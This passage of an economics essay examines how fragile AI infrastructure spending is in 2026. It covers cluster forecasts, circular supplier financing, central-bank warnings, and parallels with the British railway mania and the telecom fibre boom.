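Aschenbrenner expected the largest training clusters to grow about threefold a year and total AI investment to double every year. Halfway from 2022 to his final forecasts for 2030, his record is good, except on revenue:

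| | Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster | About 1 million H100 equivalents | 1.475 million at Colossus 2 in November |
| Its cost | Tens of billions of dollars | $35.8 billion in June |
| AI investment | About $500 billion worldwide | About $555 billion at four companies alone |
| AI revenue at one large company | $100 billion a year by about the middle of the year | $68 billion a year at Anthropic in the third quarter, the highest reported |

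Aschenbrenner's forecasts for 2030 are much bolder. They include $8 trillion a year of AI investment, close to what growth of 1.8× a year would produce, and a single cluster that costs over $1 trillion and draws 100 gigawatts. Morgan Stanley expects five of the largest companies to have about 120 gigawatts between them in 2028. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach credits him with recognising early that electricity would be harder to get than chips. Dubach also reports that buyers of the largest gas turbines now wait up to six years, so a company that ordered in late 2026 might not receive them until after 2030.

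Carey treated the companies' budgets as fixed, while Aschenbrenner expected revenue from AI to keep raising them. Spending has grown faster than Aschenbrenner forecast, even though AI revenue has grown more slowly than he expected. The companies paid for the rest with profits from older businesses and outside money.

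## The case that AI spending is more fragile

Outside money can disappear much faster than a company's own cash flow, because lenders and shareholders decide each time a company asks for more and can change their minds within weeks. AI companies rely more on outside money in 2026 than they did in 2024, so disappointing revenue could now reduce capex by several times the cash lost.

### How a disappointment would spread

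Suppose a hyperscaler expects operating cash flow of $150 billion next year and plans to raise another $50 billion from outside, all for capex. AI revenue then grows more slowly than expected, and operating cash flow is only $140 billion.

Share prices react first because they depend on growth many years ahead. If a share will pay $1 next year and 5% more each year after that, an investor who requires a 9% return will value it at $25, which is 1 / (0.09 − 0.05). If the investor lowers the growth forecast to 4%, that value falls by 20%, to $20.

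Raising money by selling shares gets harder when share prices fall. In its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England tested a scenario in which US share prices fall 45% over six quarters. A company whose shares fell by the same percentage would have to sell 82% more of them to raise the same amount.

Borrowing also becomes more expensive in the same scenario, because the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments rises by 3.5 percentage points. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. An extra 3.5 points on that sum would cost $10.7 billion a year, or 1.4% of the capital spending that the four largest hyperscalers plan for 2026. Higher interest alone would therefore barely slow the hyperscalers. It would do more harm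 to companies that already pay high rates, and some lenders might refuse to lend at all.

If the hyperscaler can now raise only $20 billion from outsiders, its capex falls from $200 billion to $160 billion. It has already committed $80 billion to half-finished buildings and other contracts, so the whole cut falls on new orders, which drop from $120 billion to $80 billion. Cash flow has fallen by 7%, capex by 20% and new orders by a third. If outsiders had still supplied the full $50 billion, capex would have fallen by only 5%.

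The company's suppliers lose even more in proportion. A chip maker might have $100 billion of sales, $30 billion of manufacturing costs and $20 billion of research and other fixed costs. If all its customers cut their orders by a third, its manufacturing costs fall too but its fixed costs don't, so its profit drops from $50 billion to about $27 billion. The chip maker then has less money to invest in AI developers, so they rent less computing, and the hyperscaler's revenue falls again.

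A stock-market fall could also hurt the older businesses that pay for most clusters. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, expect the loss of wealth from a US-led fall to spread worldwide, according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026). Households tend to spend less when they lose wealth, and companies usually cut advertising in a downturn. Alphabet and Meta could therefore lose advertising revenue at the same time as AI revenue disappoints.

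The early part of this sequence happened in November 2026. Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, though prices later partly recovered. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that lower-rated AI companies' borrowing costs also rose relative to those of governments. But analysts' forecasts of hyperscaler capex were higher in December than in August, so the fall in share prices had not yet led them to expect fewer orders.

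### When a supplier funds its own customer

In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, which then spends some of it on the supplier's products. For example, Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in return for shares, according to *The economics of the AI boom*, an online analysis. OpenAI spends heavily on renting computing from cloud companies, which buy Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI spent the whole $30 billion on computing, and computing equipment made up 60% of the cost, the same share as in hyperscalers' capital spending, up to $18 billion could go to Nvidia and other hardware makers.

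Nvidia gives up $30 billion in cash for OpenAI shares and gets back perhaps $18 billion in sales, some of which covers the cost of making the chips. The deal pays off only if the shares hold their value. Meanwhile, Nvidia's sales look stronger than they would if OpenAI had to rely on revenue from its own customers.

The International Monetary Fund has reviewed 14 deals of this kind since 2023. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, report that the deals combined about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt with $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. The money advanced equals about two-thirds of the promised revenue. The customers will spend some of it on other things, so they have to find at least a third of the $1.4 trillion elsewhere, and probably much more.

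The IMF calls the danger "wrong-way risk", according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for shares in a developer that has promised to rent $20 billion of computing from it. If the developer runs short of money, it might rent only half as much, and its shares might lose 80% of their value. The cloud company would lose $10 billion of sales and $8 billion on its investment at the same time. If it had bought government bonds instead, it would have lost only the sales. Any loans made because of the promised sales would also become riskier.

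Circular financing can still be a reasonable way to fund a growing customer. A supplier may know more than a bank about how much its customer can sell, and the customer never has to repay money it received for shares. OpenAI and Anthropic also have large sales to final customers, so there is real demand. But each round of supplier funding makes it harder to tell how much computing final customers' spending could pay for on its own.

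### Why many spenders can stop together

Companies that decide separately how much to spend are less independent if they rely on the same customer. *The economics of the AI boom* puts OpenAI's promises to its suppliers at about $1.15 trillion over the next decade, including about $350 billion to Broadcom, $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. If OpenAI could pay only half, its suppliers would together lose an average of $57 billion a year. Microsoft could probably absorb its share, but Oracle, with a credit rating one step above speculative grade, might have to cut its own orders.

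The hyperscalers increasingly share lenders too. Stan, citing IMF figures, reports that they issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider relatively safe), up from less than 1% in 2024. The Bank of England estimates a share of about 8% for 2026. An insurer that decides it holds too much AI debt will probably buy fewer bonds from all five companies, even if only one has disappointed it.

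Riskier lending has become even more concentrated in AI. The Bank of England reports that AI companies accounted for 41% of new US high-yield borrowing, excluding refinancing, in the first half of 2026. At the end of 2025, they made up 1% of a leading index of such bonds. The Bank also cites an OECD estimate that the share of private credit going to AI rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

Financial trouble can also spread through the separate companies that own leased data centres. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the BIS, calls their obligations "shadow borrowing" and notes that banks provide these companies with credit lines. If private lenders refuse to renew such a company's loans, it may draw on its bank credit line. If it still can't pay, its lenders may call on the hyperscaler's guarantee. The hyperscaler would then owe money on one site while it was struggling to finance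 another.

Public programmes were not connected in this way. Britain's cancellation of the Edinburgh supercomputer gave Oak Ridge's lenders no reason to ask for a higher interest rate. Governments can all run short of tax revenue in a recession, but they don't rely on one another's purchases to fund their own.

### How official warnings have changed

Official concern grew over 2026 as AI companies borrowed more. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a short BIS paper, described the risks to the economy and the financial system as moderate. In April, the IMF (2026) still considered the effect of circular financing on financial stability "modest". By October, Vamvakidis and Wu listed an AI-driven market fall as one of three main risks to global markets, alongside cyberattacks and rising government bond yields.

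By June 2026, the BIS itself had become much more worried. Its *Annual Economic Report 2026* warned that disappointing returns "could trigger a sudden pullback in financing" and lead to a long investment bust (quoted in Fortune, 2026). According to The Next Web (2026), the BIS thought the disruption to credit markets could be comparable to that of 2008.

The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and says this makes trouble in one area more likely to spread to another. The Bank puts the amount hyperscalers could owe at slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt, leases, guarantees and promised purchases. Much of that pays for things the companies will receive later, and most of it would become a loss only if they couldn't use or sell what they had bought.

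Central banks mainly want to know whether an AI slump would cause a financial crisis. The Bank of England found that British banks could withstand its scenario, although British output would end up 2.2 percentage points lower. That doesn't mean AI spending would survive, because a 45% fall in share prices could stop the growth of AI capital spending for years without causing any bank to fail.

*The AI investment race*, a paper by BIS economist Rungcharoenkitkul, examines why spending might be too high. In its model, companies compete for a few dominant positions and commit more than the technology is worth to society. A textbook contest shows how this can happen. Five companies compete for $1 trillion of revenue, and each receives a share equal to its share of their total spending. If the other four spend $160 billion each, the fifth does best by spending $160 billion too, because beyond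 that point an extra dollar of spending wins less than a dollar of revenue. The same holds for each company, so together they spend $800 billion to earn $1 trillion. If revenue turns out 30% lower than expected, they lose $100 billion between them.

Rungcharoenkitkul estimates that companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, and up to three times in some cases. Returning to the efficient level would mean cutting spending by a third to two-thirds. The estimate depends on the assumption that a few winners take most of the revenue. If several AI companies can prosper, as several cloud companies have, the race is less wasteful and the necessary cut is smaller.

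### Two earlier building booms

*The AI investment race* lists the British railway mania and the dotcom boom among the precedents for AI investment. In both, private investors paid for most of the construction, and the technology proved as useful as its promoters had hoped.

British investors bought railway shares in the 1840s by paying a small deposit and promising the rest in instalments, which the company called in as it built the line. Share prices peaked in 1845 and fell by about two-thirds over the next five years. But shareholders still owed their instalments, so construction spending kept rising until 1847, when it exceeded £40 million, or about 7% of British output. Spending fell by roughly three-quarters by the early 1850s, and companies abandoned about a third of the lines that Parliament had approved. Even so, the network more than doubled in length between 1845 and 1850, and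 much of it stayed in use for over a century. The original shareholders mostly earned poor returns.

American telecom companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable after a 1996 law opened their markets to more competition. Their capital spending reached about $120 billion in 2000, or 1.2% of US output. Many of the new companies relied on bonds and bank loans, and equipment makers lent money to their own customers. In 1998, for example, Lucent agreed to lend Winstar, a young telecom company, up to $2 billion to buy equipment and services. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, owing Lucent more than $700 million.

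Telecom capital spending had fallen by more than half by 2003. Sales at Nortel, a large equipment maker, dropped from about $30 billion in 2000 to less than $11 billion in 2002. The industry's annual capital spending was about $102 billion in 2022, still below its 2000 level even before adjusting for inflation. Most of the new fibre carried no traffic at first, but buyers acquired it cheaply. Global Crossing, which owned a fibre network, listed $22 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in 2002, and a Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. Internet companies later found plenty of use for such cables.

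| | British railways, 1840s | US telecoms, around 2000 | AI clusters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | About 7% of British output | About 1.2% of US output | About 2.3% of US output, for the four largest spenders |
| Main funding | Shares paid for in instalments | Bonds, loans and supplier credit, plus cash flow at older companies | Operating cash flow, with more and more outside money |
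| Fall from the peak | About three-quarters | More than half | No fall yet |
| Time from peak to low point | About five years | About three years | Unknown |
| What became of the assets | Long use, poor returns for investors | Idle at first, then cheap and widely used | In heavy use |

### How close the likeness is

The biggest difference from the telecom boom is that today's largest spenders are very profitable. Many young telecom companies had never made a profit, and WorldCom, one of the largest in the industry, had faked part of its profits. Demand also looks stronger now, because cloud companies can't build fast enough to satisfy their customers, whereas most telecom fibre had no traffic to carry.

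But profitable companies also overbuilt in the railway mania. Several established railways that had paid good dividends for years added branch lines, partly to keep rivals out of their territory. The hyperscalers' defensive spending is similar. CoreWeave, OpenAI and to some extent Oracle depend on outside money, which makes them more like the young telecom companies.

AI chips also lose value much faster than track or fibre. A cable left unused from 2001 to 2006 was still good. If performance per dollar keeps rising 1.36× a year, a chip left idle for five years will have only about a fifth of the performance that the same money would then buy. Investors who buy chips too early therefore can't wait for demand, as fibre investors could, without losing most of their money. Buildings and grid connections last longer, though the Bank of England warned in July that a data centre can become outdated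 if it can't support the newest chips.

Because chips have short lives, a fall in AI spending could be steeper than the telecom bust but also end sooner, provided customers still want the computing. Telecom companies had no need to replace their unused fibre, so the surplus depressed orders for years. AI companies will have to replace many of their chips within about five years to keep the same computing power.

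### A stress test

The hardware cost of leading AI systems grew 1.9× a year between 2019 and 2025. If AI spending grew at that rate for three years, it would reach 6.9 times its starting level. It would then have to fall by 85% to return to that level, a deeper fall than in either the railways or the telecoms. If it halved and stayed flat, it would still be 3.4 times as high as a public budget that started at the same level and never grew. After a fall of three-quarters, as in the railways, it would be 1.7 times as high.

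A public budget that grew 6% a year, the long-run rate for American flagship supercomputers, would take 21 years to reach 3.4 times its starting size. It would take less than four years at the 2019 to 2025 rate of 38% a year, but the jump to exascale inflated that rate.

Spending in any year only adds to the chips that companies already have. In the table, each year's chips work for five years, and performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.36 a year until spending peaks in the third year. Total installed computing power at the end of that year is set to 100.

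| Spending after the peak year | Later gain in performance per dollar | One year later | Three years later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves, then stays flat | 1.36× a year | 141 | 263 | 427 |
| Halves, then stays flat | None | 130 | 179 | 155 |
| Falls 85%, then stays flat | 1.36× a year | 111 | 137 | 124 |
| Falls 85%, then stays flat | None | 108 | 113 | 45 |

Installed computing power keeps growing for at least two years in every case, even when spending collapses and chips stop improving, because most of the chips are new and the few due for retirement are slow. About 62% of the computing power at the peak comes from chips bought in the peak year. This becomes a problem in the fifth year after the peak, when those chips all retire together.

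Growth in installed computing power would still slow sharply, from about 2.6-fold over the next year without a slump to 1.4-fold in the table's best case. The slowdown would affect the largest new clusters more than the total, because a company has to buy a great many new chips at once to build a record-breaking cluster.

Performance per dollar would probably keep improving. Chip makers would have less revenue to spend on research, but they would also have to compete harder for the remaining orders. If the recent 20% rise in AI chip prices reversed, each dollar spent on chips would buy 20% more computing. A slump might therefore raise performance per dollar for a year or two, then slow its improvement because companies had developed fewer new chips.

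### What could prevent a fall, and what would only soften it

Strong balance sheets can prevent a fall in spending if the only problem is panicked lenders. The four largest hyperscalers could pay for about 80% of their planned 2026 spending from operating cash flow, and their savings could cover much of the rest.

That protection weakens as capex outgrows cash flow. Suppose the four companies plan to spend $1.1 trillion in 2027 and their operating cash flow grows by 23%, its recent trend, to about $740 billion. If they lost all outside funding, they would have to cut planned capex by a third unless they used their savings. Capex would fall only to its 2026 level, so these four companies look able to survive a panic that affected only their financing. Oracle and the specialist clouds would have to make much deeper cuts.

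If customers stop wanting more computing, even a company that can easily afford another cluster has no good reason to build it. Meta cut its capex in 2023 even though it was in no financial danger.

Long contracts mostly delay a fall in spending. The hyperscalers' commitments of more than $3 trillion would keep some construction going after investors lost confidence, as instalments that shareholders still owed kept British railway building going for two years after share prices peaked. After a brief scare, the delay might give revenue enough time to catch up. If revenue doesn't catch up, the hyperscalers have to pay for even more capacity that they can't sell. A contract also protects a supplier only while the customer can pay, as Lucent found when Winstar could not.

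If the chips' owners failed, others would buy the chips cheaply and keep them running. That would preserve the supply of computing and help scientists and small companies that can't afford current prices, but it wouldn't protect spending on new clusters. If a bankrupt company's nearly new chips sold at half price, makers of new chips would need more than two years of progress at 1.36× a year to match that speed per dollar without cutting prices. Many customers would buy the used chips first. Cheap computing might eventually attract enough new users to revive orders, as cheap fibre helped internet companies to grow, but it would make the first years of the slump worse for chip makers.
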